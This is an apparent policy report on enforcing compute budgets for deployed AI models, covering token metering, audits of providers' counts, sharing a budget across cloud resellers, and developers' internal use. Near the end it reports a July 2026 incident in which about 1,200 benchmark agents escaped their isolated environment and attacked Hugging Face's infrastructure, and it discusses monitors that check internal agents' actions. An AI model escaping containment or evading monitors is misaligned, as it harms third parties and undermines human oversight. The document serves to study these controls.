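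Readiness in this sense doesn't mean that a mechanism would withstand cheating. Ansari rates that separately, against twelve kinds of adversary: developers, deployers (whoever runs the model), users and people who fine-tune it, each at three levels of capability. The mechanisms closest to a usage budget score as follows:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
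|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token accounting per request | Deployable | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Cache and reasoning-token accounting | Deployable | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Account identity and request tracing | Deployable | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Rate limits | Deployable | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Energy and cost monitoring per request | Speculative | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The deployer is the most important adversary for a deployment-wide budget, because the deployer would have to obey the limit. Neither kind of token accounting is rated adequate against a dishonest deployer at any level of capability, though token accounting does have adequate ratings against other adversaries. Rate limits are rated adequate only against the least capable deployers and users.

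Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty mechanisms inadequate against a state-level deployer and three partial: rate limits, cryptographic signing of an agent's actions, and attestation by trusted hardware. The main reason is that a state can run the model on its own machines, where the provider can't measure usage. Ansari gives rate limits partial credit because such a deployer would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. A state with enough chips of its own could reach that scale without one.

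Energy metering scores worst because none of the providers offers it per request. Data centres have power meters and the chips report their own power use, so Ansari attributes the lack of per-request energy data in the API to the providers' product decisions. EU reporting rules for data centres might change this within two years.

These are one researcher's judgements of what companies say they offer, not tests of whether the meters are accurate. They support the fairly narrow conclusion that a regulator could soon require token records from cooperative companies, but would need other evidence to know whether the records were true.

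### From tokens to energy

Even an honest token count needs converting. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Token-as-a-Utility*, propose a common unit for AI services so that different operators can bill each other for the use of different models. Their starting point is that requests running together share each reading of the model's weights, while the chip reads each request's stored context separately:

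memory read per output token = W/n + K

Let W be the size of the active weights and K the size of one request's stored context. Ten requests that run together need W + 10K of data per step. Running them one after another needs 10W + 10K for the same work and takes much more chip time. A meter that counts a fixed amount for each request, whatever else is running, gives the same total in both cases. Aun and colleagues conclude that no meter can simultaneously add up across requests, ignore other traffic and exactly match the resources used. For a small model on their hardware, they calculate that an output token takes 22.5 times as much chip time when a request runs alone as when 70 run together.

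This is a problem for budgets in chip-hours or energy, but much less of one for budgets in FLOP, because each token takes about the same amount of arithmetic however many requests share the chip.

Their solution is to define one unit as the generation of one token by Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, under fixed conditions that include 32 requests running at once. They measured the energy used per unit at 0.242 joules. The operator also records how many requests were actually running at once and corrects its energy estimate to match.

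Researchers tested the correction on three Nvidia RTX 5000 Ada workstation cards at a Malaysian university. They fitted an energy model under controlled conditions, then left it unchanged and compared its estimates with the cards' own energy readings in eight 150-second runs that replayed real traffic. When the estimate for Llama assumed 32 simultaneous requests throughout, it was up to 70.5% too low, so at worst the true energy use was more than three times the estimate. With the recorded number of requests, the error was at most 9%.

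The error reached 26% for gpt-oss-20b, a sparse open-weight model from OpenAI. The energy model used a fixed figure for the amount of weights the cards read at each step, but different requests use different parts of a sparse model. The cards read 4.1 gigabytes per step for one request and 13.2 gigabytes for 64 requests. The error was an overestimate, so a provider whose energy budget was metered this way would have to stop after using about 79% of it.

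Many commercial models are sparse, so the 26% figure is more relevant to them than the 9%. But the test was small, and large providers use different chips and spread one model across several. The readings also covered only the cards, not the rest of the server or the cooling.

Aun and colleagues also recommend keeping the details of each request so that anyone who later improves the conversion formula can recalculate old usage exactly. In their simulation, recalculating from monthly-style totals of requests and tokens gave errors of up to 5.6%.

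Aun and colleagues' design has two meters. One counts tokens where requests enter the system. The other, in the software that runs the model, also counts tokens and records how many requests share each chip. The two token counts must match exactly for every request. This should catch faults, but the researchers acknowledge that both meters are inside one operator's trust boundary. An operator who wanted to cheat could change both. The researchers say auditing depends on an outside auditor and on detection methods that nobody yet offers as a service.

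### Auditing the count

Research on such audits began with worries about overcharging, especially for reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that reasoning tokens are not visible through the API but that customers pay for them as output. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a provider can inflate the token count by reporting a higher number or by padding the reasoning with text that contributes little. Only a falsely reported count would necessarily be an error in a compute budget, since padding that the model actually generates uses compute.

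*CoIn* (2025) proposes that the provider commit to cryptographic fingerprints of the hidden reasoning. An outside auditor checks the token count against these fingerprints and tests whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. In experiments, this detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* instead estimates how many reasoning tokens a question and its answer would have required, and compares the estimate with the reported number.

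A third method covers text that the customer can see. The number of tokens in a text isn't fixed, because a model can build the same word from one token or from several shorter ones. A provider could therefore bill for seven tokens when the model generated four. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, have an auditor send questions to the provider and keep a running score, which starts at 1:

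new score = old score × (1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens))

The expected number is calculated from the model's probabilities for each next token, and λ is a positive number that sets how strongly each answer affects the score. The auditor flags the provider if the score exceeds 20, which keeps the chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider below 5%. In tests with several open-weight models, the method caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers. For a closed model, the developer would have to give the auditor access to the probabilities, perhaps because a regulator required it.

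*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then tested all three methods against a provider that was trying to deceive the auditor. The provider could inflate its counts without detection by an average of 1,469% under CoIn, 247% under the predictive method and 51% under the running score. The paper attributes all three failures to the auditor's reliance on evidence that the provider supplies. It recommends tying the count to something the provider doesn't control, such as attested hardware, a cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party that reruns the request.

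### When undercounting pays

All of this research assumes that providers want to overreport tokens. A provider close to a compute cap would want to underreport them, and an audit designed for billing may miss that completely. In the running-score method, each underreported answer multiplies the score by less than 1, which moves it away from the threshold. A provider that hides half its tokens therefore looks more honest than one that reports them all.

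An auditor could test for underreporting by adding a second score with the subtraction reversed, but Hoque and colleagues say that a two-sided test would need careful calibration to avoid false alarms. They found that the method's estimate of the expected number tends to be too high for ordinary reasoning text, so honest providers already appear to underreport slightly. Unless the auditor corrected for this first, the reversed test would wrongly flag some of them. The predictive method may be easier to adapt, because it can flag a count that is far below its estimate as well as one far above. CoIn would be harder to adapt, because an auditor can't detect omitted reasoning from fingerprints of the reasoning that a provider submits.

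Within a request, hidden tokens are the easiest to undercount, because anyone with the right software can roughly count the tokens in a visible answer. In the earlier example of 4,000 reasoning tokens and a 1,000-token answer, a provider that reported only 400 reasoning tokens would cut the recorded output by 72% without changing anything the customer sees. It could also record new input as cached, or claim to have used a smaller model than it did. Billing audits look for the opposite substitution, where a customer pays for a large model and gets a cheaper one.

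Customers would also stop being a check on the provider's count. They have a reason to complain if they suspect overcharging, but undercounting lowers their bills and keeps the service running.

A regulator could require a seller's reported token count to match its bills, so that every hidden token costs the seller money. This works only if the price per token stays the same. Suppose a seller capped at 100 trillion tokens a month generates 200 trillion but reports and bills for only half. At the old price, it earns no more than an honest seller and pays for twice the computation. But its customers get two tokens for each one billed, so they might accept up to double the price. The check also fails for flat monthly subscriptions, which don't bill by the token.

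A provider could even more simply leave whole requests out of the log, which an audit of individual usage records can't detect. An auditor could send requests from accounts that look like any other customer's and later check that they all appear in the log. If the provider randomly omitted 10% of requests, the chance that 50 test requests would all appear is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This test wouldn't detect the omission if the provider left out only the requests of one large customer it trusted.

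## Adding up usage and enforcing one limit across sellers

A provider's meter covers only the requests its own servers handle. To limit a model that several companies sell, someone has to collect a usage figure from each company, remove any usage counted twice, and tell them all to stop running the model before the total passes the limit.

### Who holds which record

Five kinds of company hold part of the evidence:

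| Company | Which model ran | Tokens | Chip-hours | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes, where it runs the model itself; otherwise what the seller passes on | For chips it owns or rents | Its direct customers, but not their users |
| Cloud that resells the model | Yes, though not always the details of its design | Yes, where the cloud runs it | Yes | The account holder |
| Cloud that rents out bare chips | Usually not | No | Yes | No, only the company renting the chips |
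| Routing service, which forwards requests to other providers | The name of the model it requested | For the requests it forwards | No | Its own account holders |
| Customer | The name of the model it paid for | Its own | No | Often |

Only a company that runs the model can match the tokens it processes to the chip-hours it uses. A cloud provider that only rents out chips may know that a developer used 100,000 of them in March, but not how many were serving a particular model and how many were training the next one. The company running the model rarely knows who the end users are, since a travel website with a million visitors may use a single account. Enforcing a limit on the model's total doesn't require users' names, but a regulator would need to know more about them to exempt some uses or investigate others.

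One company can also appear in several rows. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion on computing power from Google (by 2033), $110 billion from Amazon (by 2036) and $44.9 billion from Microsoft. All three also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, so Google's logs, for example, contain both the chip-hours Anthropic rents and the chip-hours Google uses to serve Claude.

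### Anthropic's sales through three clouds

Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus (its S-1 filing) is the best public evidence of how much of a leading model's traffic goes through resellers. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of the company's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hindustan Times reports that the share was 48% in the first half of 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), sales through Amazon and Google rose from 11% of revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025.

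Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so the three marketplaces brought in more than $13 billion. But Strauss and O'Reilly note that the filing doesn't break that figure down by cloud. It also omits the number of tokens Anthropic's models processed and how much of the company's contracted computing capacity is in use.

Revenue is a poor substitute for the missing token counts. At the list prices for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a dollar buys a million cached input tokens or 20,000 output tokens, so the same revenue could correspond to token counts that differ 50-fold. Developers also account for resale differently. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud provider's fee as a cost. Reuters estimates that fee at 16 cents per dollar in 2025. OpenAI has told investors that counting the full payment inflates Anthropic's revenue.

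Strauss and O'Reilly want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require companies to report token volumes, using a common definition of a token, much as it requires oil companies to report barrels. Investors would then have a total for each company. Enforcing a deployment-wide budget would require each company that runs a model to report that model's total, far more often than shareholders need.

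### What the clouds report to Anthropic

How much of a model's usage Anthropic can count itself depends on who runs the model. On Bedrock, Amazon's main service for selling access to models, that is AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS also offers a separate service in which Anthropic runs the model and AWS handles billing and identity, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. The two services have similar customers, but Anthropic meters usage itself only on the second.

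Microsoft's arrangement resembles the second service. Microsoft says Anthropic operates the inference, which runs in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic stores usage and billing data on its own systems outside Azure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

For Bedrock, Anthropic depends on usage figures from AWS. AWS's May 2026 service terms allow it to share information about a customer's use of a model with the model's developer, excluding the customer's content. They don't require AWS to share anything, and they set no schedule for sharing. An older version of Anthropic's own Bedrock terms stated that Anthropic receives usage data from AWS. In June 2026, AWS added a clause about requests from Anthropic products such as Claude Code, according to a comparison of the terms by ConductAtlas (2026). The clause allows AWS to tell Anthropic which product labels these requests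 carry, so that Anthropic can attribute usage to each product.

Similarly, under Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Vertex AI, Google hosted the model and collected the fees, and Anthropic received usage data, including how much each customer used the model.

Anthropic must already receive regular sales figures from all three clouds, because it sets the prices and records the revenue. It could probably produce a monthly total for each model with little new infrastructure. But none of these terms guarantees the hourly or minute-by-minute figures that enforcement would require.

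Bedrock customers can also fine-tune some models on their own data, and under AWS's terms the original developer has no access to the result. If fine-tuned versions of Anthropic's models share the original's budget, AWS would have to count their usage, since Anthropic couldn't inspect the models to check it.

### Double counting and gaps

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that sends its requests to a routing service, which buys access to Claude on Bedrock. One request of 10,000 tokens then appears in the records of the coding company, the routing service and AWS. If all three report it, the regulator counts 30,000 tokens. Anthropic might report it a fourth time, using figures from AWS.

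Anthropic's terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* forbid customers from reselling access without Anthropic's approval. But they let customers build Claude into products for their own users, so chains like this one are ordinary.

The simplest way to avoid counting tokens twice is to have only the company that runs the model report them. AWS would then report Bedrock traffic, and Anthropic would report traffic on Claude Platform on AWS. An auditor could still use reports from routing services and customers to check the total, but wouldn't add them to it.

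A law that placed the duty on "the seller" would work much less well. Bedrock's terms list Anthropic's models as sold by Anthropic, but AWS runs them and sends the invoice, so Anthropic would have to report Claude usage that it doesn't meter. The same page lists Alibaba's Qwen models as sold by AWS, so AWS would have to report usage of those. If the law instead named "the provider", Anthropic and AWS could each reasonably conclude that the other was responsible.

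These mistakes can be large. If a developer serves half of a model's tokens itself and cloud providers serve the other half, a total that counts the providers' half twice is 150% of the true figure, and a total that omits it is 50%. Two readings of the rule could therefore give totals that differ by a factor of three for the same traffic.

Two records of the same tokens are still useful for catching errors. The company that runs the model could report the tokens it processed, and the company that bills customers could separately report the tokens it billed. Today both companies have some reason to count accurately, because the cloud keeps a share of each sale and passes the rest to the developer. Under a binding cap, though, both would earn more if they agreed to leave some sales out.

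### Privacy and competition

Adding up usage requires very little private information. A daily report could list only the model's name, the seller and a few token counts. Checking the report is harder, because an auditor needs the text to recount the tokens, and many customers pay for services that don't keep it. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock's strictest setting writes no requests or answers to durable storage. AWS gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose text it doesn't keep under any setting.

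Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a June 2026 policy with stricter rules for the company's most capable models. Sellers of Claude Fable 5 must keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days on every platform, including the three clouds, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. The policy is a useful precedent for a deployment-wide budget, which would also have to apply to a model wherever it runs.

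The rules on who receives a model's prompts and answers can change quickly. At first, customers who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). For earlier models, this text had stayed with AWS. In September, AWS removed the language about transfers to Anthropic from its terms, as ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) documents. AWS now keeps the text for up to 30 days and doesn't share it with model developers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and some large customers are exempt from retention until the end of 2026. An auditor who wanted to recount Fable 5's tokens on Bedrock would need access from AWS rather than Anthropic, and would have to finish within a month.

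Competition law affects who may see the token counts. In its filing, Anthropic calls the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times, and warns that their ties to Anthropic have drawn antitrust scrutiny. Each seller could use current counts to see how fast its rivals were growing. In the United States and the European Union, competitors can break the law by exchanging sales data this recent, even if they never discuss prices.

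An independent body could collect the counts and tell each seller only how much more it may use. This would be safer than publishing the total, because if there were only two sellers, each could subtract its own usage from the total to find the other's.

A cap that the sellers organised among themselves would raise a bigger problem, because competitors who agree to limit output and divide it up are acting as a cartel. A limit set by statute would avoid most of this risk. A developer that limited its own distributors would probably also face less risk than rival clouds that limited each other.

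### Compute provisioning audits

The most detailed recent proposal for collecting figures from clouds comes from research on export controls. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose "compute provisioning audits", which would check how much compute each cloud customer has received. The US government could use them if it let foreign clouds buy American chips on condition that they sold only a limited amount of compute to certain customers. The audit has four steps:

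1. The cloud gathers its records of which chips each customer used, along with billing records and, where available, measurements of utilisation or power.
2. For each customer, it estimates compute from the hardware, using the formula given earlier. If it can't measure utilisation, it applies a default figure or estimates compute from power use.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks that they match the total chip-hours it billed.
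4. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, or to an accredited auditor.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the audits to customers above some threshold of chip-hours per quarter, because the records are sensitive. They also point out that a customer could stay below any limit by dividing its work among several cloud providers. To catch this, the providers would probably need a shared platform for comparing usage, like those banks use to detect fraud.

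Much of this would suit a deployment-wide budget. The clouds already hold the records, and Avellar and Grunewald selected only methods that could be running within about a year. But their audit totals compute by customer, and a budget needs totals by model. If Anthropic rents chips from four clouds, the audit would show the total for its training and the models it runs itself. That total would leave out the Claude traffic that AWS serves on Bedrock, because AWS's customers there are the businesses sending requests. The clouds would have to record which model each chip was running, which a cloud that rents out bare chips usually doesn't know.

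Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective, meaning that a sophisticated company could find ways around them, but this rating is their judgement rather than a test result. The cloud provider does the calculation and supplies the documents, which it could falsify. The legal basis is also incomplete. As of July 2026, US export rules didn't directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, although a bill before Congress would allow them to, and no system existed for accrediting auditors.

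Reports twice a year could support a fine, but they couldn't keep a model within its budget. At the 10^20 FLOP/s of the earlier example, a model uses 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in six months, about six times its 30-day allowance, before anyone outside the cloud providers sees its usage.

### A shared counter

To stop a model at its limit, the sellers need a total that is nearly up to date. In the simplest design, each seller regularly reports its usage to a central counter, which tells everyone to stop when the budget runs out. Sellers keep serving requests while the latest reports and the order to stop are on their way, so the total can go over:

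overshoot = total rate of use × reporting delay

The table shows the overshoot for a model that uses its budget at a steady rate.

| Delay | Share of a daily budget | Share of a 30-day budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.01% | 0.0004% |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 1 day | 100% | 3.3% |
| 30 days | 3,000% | 100% |

A ten-minute delay would therefore be acceptable for almost any purpose, and daily reports would be good enough for a monthly budget. Monthly reports would be of little use for either. If traffic is three times its average when the budget runs out, the overshoot also triples.

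The counter can prevent overshoot by ordering the stop early, holding back a reserve equal to the highest possible rate of use multiplied by the delay. If the sellers' chips could together run the model at no more than three times the average rate, a ten-minute delay would require a reserve of 2.1% of the daily budget. Some of that reserve would usually go unused.

Requests already in progress add to the delay. When a seller accepts a request, it can't know how long the answer will be, and cutting the answer short wastes the compute already used on it. If sellers let every request finish, the overshoot grows by the compute still needed to complete the unfinished answers.

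A lost connection is more serious. A seller that can't reach the counter must either refuse customers or continue without permission. If sellers must refuse, a fault in one central system could take a popular model offline around the world. If they may continue, a two-hour fault affecting all of them would let up to 8.3% of a daily budget be used untracked at the steady rate, and a seller near its limit might be slow to repair the connection.

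### Leases

Leases avoid overshoot by dividing up the budget in advance. The central counter allocates each seller a portion, called a lease, which the seller can use without asking again. When the lease runs out, the seller requests another. As long as the leases never total more than the budget and every seller stops when its own lease is used up, total usage stays within the limit, however slow the messages are. A seller that loses its connection can keep working until its lease runs out. Sellers must still reserve enough of the lease to finish the requests they have accepted.

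The drawback is that compute can be stranded with sellers that don't need it. Suppose ten sellers each hold a lease of 1% of the budget and the counter has nothing left to hand out. One seller spends its lease and asks for more. The counter must refuse, even though the other nine may still hold up to 9% of the budget between them. More generally:

largest stranded amount = (number of sellers − 1) × size of a lease

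Leases of 0.1% would reduce the stranded amount to 0.9%, but sellers would have to renew about 1,000 times in each budget period instead of 100. That is trivial communication for ten large companies, but it would matter more if the budget covered thousands of separate installations.

A common approach in research on distributed counting is to start with large leases and shrink them as the limit approaches. With ten sellers, the counter divides the budget into twenty equal leases, gives one to each seller and keeps ten for renewals. Once it has handed out all ten renewals, sellers have used at least ten full leases, or half the budget. The counter then recalls the unused compute and divides it into twenty smaller leases. Each round at least halves what remains, so after seven rounds less than 1% is left. This takes about seventy renewals and seven recalls, compared with roughly 1,000 renewals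 for fixed leases of similar precision. Sellers have to pause briefly during each recall, and if one doesn't respond, the counter must count its whole lease as used.

A cap on the rate of compute needs a slightly different method. One option is distributed rate limiting, in which each seller has its own limiter and frequently adjusts its limit to match demand. If the overall cap is 100 units a second and two sellers are using 40 each, both may see 20 units free and raise their limits to 60. Together they would then exceed the cap by 20% until they next exchanged figures. If they exchange figures every ten seconds, the excess would be about 0.06% of an hour's allowance. Sellers could easily make up for that under a cap on the hourly average, but it would violate a cap that applied to every second. To enforce the stricter cap, a central counter would have to grant each increase before a seller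 could use it.

The main obstacle is therefore seller compliance rather than the technology. Both designs assume that sellers report honestly and stop when ordered to, and neither would detect a seller that kept running the model after its lease ran out.

Developers already have some contractual power to order a stop. Under the 2024 Vertex terms, Anthropic could require Google to suspend a customer's access if the law prohibited the service. The Bedrock terms in AWS's collection also allow Anthropic to suspend access and exclude liability for resulting losses. Once a legal compute budget ran out, any further service would presumably be unlawful, so these clauses should apply. But they describe suspending individual customers, with written notice where reasonable, rather than automatically stopping service for everyone within minutes.

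### Dividing the budget among sellers

If leases go to whichever seller asks first, sellers have a reason to ask for more than they need. A regulator could instead set each seller's share in advance, using one of several methods from emissions trading.

Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes giving companies above a certain size free yearly allowances for the power they use to run AI models for customers. Companies could sell unused allowances, buy more from others or save some for later years, and would pay heavy penalties for exceeding their allowances. The cap would cover all of a company's customer inference together, but not training, and no individual model would have its own limit.

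The simplest method they describe is to base allowances on past use:

allowance = reduction factor × past use

With a reduction factor of 0.9, for example, each company would receive enough for 90% of its use in a baseline year. This sets a firm total because the baseline doesn't change when companies grow, but the baseline soon becomes outdated in a fast-growing market. If compute followed revenue, shares based on Anthropic's 2024 sales would have given the clouds 32% of the budget in 2025, when they brought in 47% of sales. The total would be even further off. Anthropic earned $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a budget set at the 2025 level would have allowed only about a tenth of the following year's use.

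Bornstein and Bedi prefer a benchmark for efficiency:

allowance = the company's output × benchmark × adjustment factor

Here output means the number of FLOP the company uses, and the benchmark is the power allowed per FLOP. The adjustment factor is normally 1. A company that exactly meets the benchmark receives enough power to repeat its measured output, and one that needs half as much power per FLOP can do twice as many FLOP. A growing company can also qualify for a larger allowance when the regulator updates the company's output figure. The method therefore rewards efficiency but doesn't fix total compute. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten over time and reduce the number of FLOP, but companies that become more efficient at the same pace can keep doing just as many.

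They also offer a mathematical argument that trading reduces compute. In their model, a company chooses its compute x to balance performance against cost. Performance improves with x at a rate that depends on a constant k, each unit of compute costs a, and an allowance for one unit sells for b:

without trading: x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

with trading: x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the company uses 10 units without trading and about 7.1 with it. It uses less with trading because every unit it uses is one it could have sold or must buy. Neither formula includes the size of the company's allowance. With a fixed price, allowances work like a tax, and nothing in the model ensures that total use matches the cap. The price would have to rise to 0.03 to hold this company to 5 units. In a real market with a fixed supply of allowances, competition among buyers could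 push the price up to that level.

The regulator could auction shares of a single model's compute budget to the sellers. Companies with the highest-paying customers would probably win, and the government would receive the money. But the clouds that sell Claude also sell competing models, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they could favour their own. A cloud could buy a large share of Claude's budget and leave it unused to steer customers to its own model. This would be harder if the shares were short leases that returned to the pool when a seller didn't use them.

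Giving the whole budget to the developer would be simpler, because the developer already has a contract with each seller and the regulator would deal with only one company. But the developer would have a reason to serve its own customers first. At the 2025 fee of about 16 cents per dollar, Anthropic would earn more from scarce compute by selling it directly than through the clouds. Businesses that can buy only through their existing cloud accounts would be the first to lose access.

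Trading allowances among sellers leaves the total unchanged, so it is compatible with a limit on the scale of a deployment. But saving allowances lets sellers exceed the monthly limit later. If they used only half their monthly allowance for six months, they could use four months' worth in the seventh. The timing may hardly matter for a budget on energy use or emissions, but it matters a great deal for one meant to prevent a sudden surge of agents. Fines can also let usage exceed the limit, because a seller that earns more from an extra request than it pays in penalties will keep serving customers. A safety budget would therefore need to block requests once the limit is reached.

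The developer's long-term contracts would make a sudden cut expensive. Anthropic typically orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, and owes the three clouds minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. It could move some chips to training or to other models, but far less capacity would sit idle if the regulator announced budget changes at least 18 months in advance.

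### Which requests to refuse

If sellers accept requests in order of arrival, the budget runs out for everyone at once. With demand 10% above a 30-day budget, the model would work normally for about 27 days and then be unavailable for nearly three. Sellers could instead spread the shortage over the whole month by refusing about 9% of requests from the start, but they would have to forecast demand and adjust the percentage as demand changed.

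Random refusals would be especially wasteful for agents, because an agent that loses access at step 30 of 50 may have to start again. Sellers could refuse new tasks before interrupting existing ones, but they would need to know which requests belong to the same task. Batch jobs are easier to postpone. Sellers could also raise prices as the compute budget ran down, or offer refused customers a smaller model with a separate budget.

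Customers with reserved capacity would expect their requests to be served first. Under AWS's service terms, customers who commit to a fixed amount of Bedrock capacity can't cancel and must pay for the full term, so refusing their requests would mean charging them for a service they didn't receive. But serving them first means that all the refusals fall on other customers. If reserved customers use half of the budget and total demand exceeds the budget by 10%, the other customers lose about 17% of their requests, compared with 9% if refusals were spread evenly across all customers.

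None of these rules separates dangerous uses from harmless ones. Higher prices would drive away students and hobbyists long before they affected a well-funded group running thousands of agents. A regulator worried about such groups would need a separate limit on how much of the model's budget any one customer could use, and would have to identify customers who bought from several sellers. Without a common record of customers, a group refused by one cloud provider could send the same requests to another that had not used up its lease, and a routing service could make the switch automatically.

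## The developer's own use

No customer pays for a developer's internal use, so nobody outside the company has a record of the tokens. The developer's own record may be incomplete, because a researcher can load the weights onto a cluster of chips and run them from a script, bypassing the API that meters customers' requests.

Knowing who owns or rents the chips isn't enough to tell what they are being used for. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. In Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, its finance chief says the company uses Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips interchangeably for model development, internal work and customers. The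 same rack could therefore serve customers in the afternoon and generate training data at night.

Besides coding, testing and generating training data, the developer uses inference to monitor for misuse and to produce the practice attempts that a model learns from. Company accounts may put most of this internal use under research and development, together with training.

### How much developers use

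Anthropic's share prospectus gives the best public figures. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, of which at most $2.38 billion, or 27%, went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. A year earlier, serving paying customers took up to 44% of the spending.

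These figures don't separate training from internal inference. If Anthropic spent half of the $5.93 billion on internal inference, that inference cost about as much as serving all its paying and free users. Spending is also only a rough guide to compute, because capacity bought at short notice usually costs more per unit.

Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic rated the work by examining internal records such as Slack messages, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" is AL4, where a model completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that AI at least collaborated on it, and none was at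 AL5.

The 26% is a share of work, not of compute. A task that Claude leads might take a few thousand tokens or many millions.

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and the company's monitors checked more than a billion agent decisions that month. If each decision involved 2,000 new tokens, as in the earlier agent example, and the model had 100 billion active parameters, the month's work would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than 0.2% of what a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow over 30 days. With ten times the tokens and a model ten times as large, the work would take about 15%. A cap high enough for a popular commercial model might therefore barely restrict 30,000 internal agents.

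Other companies may use their models just as heavily, but outsiders depend on what each one chooses to publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

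### Which internal uses belong in the budget

Reinforcement learning mixes inference and training most closely. The model attempts a task many times, and a program scores each attempt, called a rollout. Training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the model produces the next batch of rollouts with the new weights. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Learning from it takes about 6, because the software runs the model forwards and then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. So:

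rollouts' share of the compute = 2G / (2G + 6T)

If the developer trains on every token it generates, rollouts take a quarter of the compute and learning from them takes the rest. If it trains on one token in three, rollouts take half. Their share of chip-hours is usually higher than their share of compute, because generation uses chips less efficiently than learning does. At 10% utilisation for generation and 40% for learning, rollouts take 57% of chip-hours even if the developer trains on every token.

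Counting rollouts would therefore make a cap on inference also partly limit training. But leaving them out would create a large loophole, because a developer could have agents do useful work, score the results, train on a few of them and call the whole operation training. The better rule is probably to count the generation and exclude the weight updates. Since the weights change after every batch, the regulator would have to count the rollouts against a cap for the family of models rather than for one set of weights.

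Synthetic data, which is text that a model writes to train another model, should count too. A recital of the EU AI Act already includes generating it in training compute, so the same operations could count toward both a training threshold and an inference budget. This is a problem only if someone adds the two figures together, which would count those operations twice. If the budget excluded synthetic data made inside the company, identical work would count only when an outsider did it. The AI Futures Project describes how an outside firm could generate data or rollouts with a developer's public model and send back the graded results. The drawback of counting synthetic data is that careful selection uses more of the budget. A developer that generates ten drafts and keeps the best one uses ten times as much compute as it would for a single draft.

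Whether to count evaluations is harder to decide, because they exist to reduce risk but can also cause harm. In July 2026, during a benchmark test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents escaped from their isolated environment, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 95% were running an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A budget based on sales would not have counted the test. A budget that included evaluations would have counted it but not prevented it, since 1,200 agents use very little compute by commercial standards. Regulators could count evaluations but reserve part of the budget for them, so that a developer that has sold the rest can still run tests.

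The case for exempting safety monitors is stronger. Anthropic passes every action of its internal agents through a monitor before the agent carries it out. If monitoring takes a sixth of the compute and counts toward the limit, a developer that has reached the limit could serve 20% more customers by switching the monitors off. Many monitors are separate, smaller models, which a budget for the main model wouldn't include. The exemption matters when copies of a model monitor other copies. It should cover only reading another system's work and returning a short verdict, because a developer could otherwise relabel a coding agent as a monitor. The developer should also record which work each exempt job checked.

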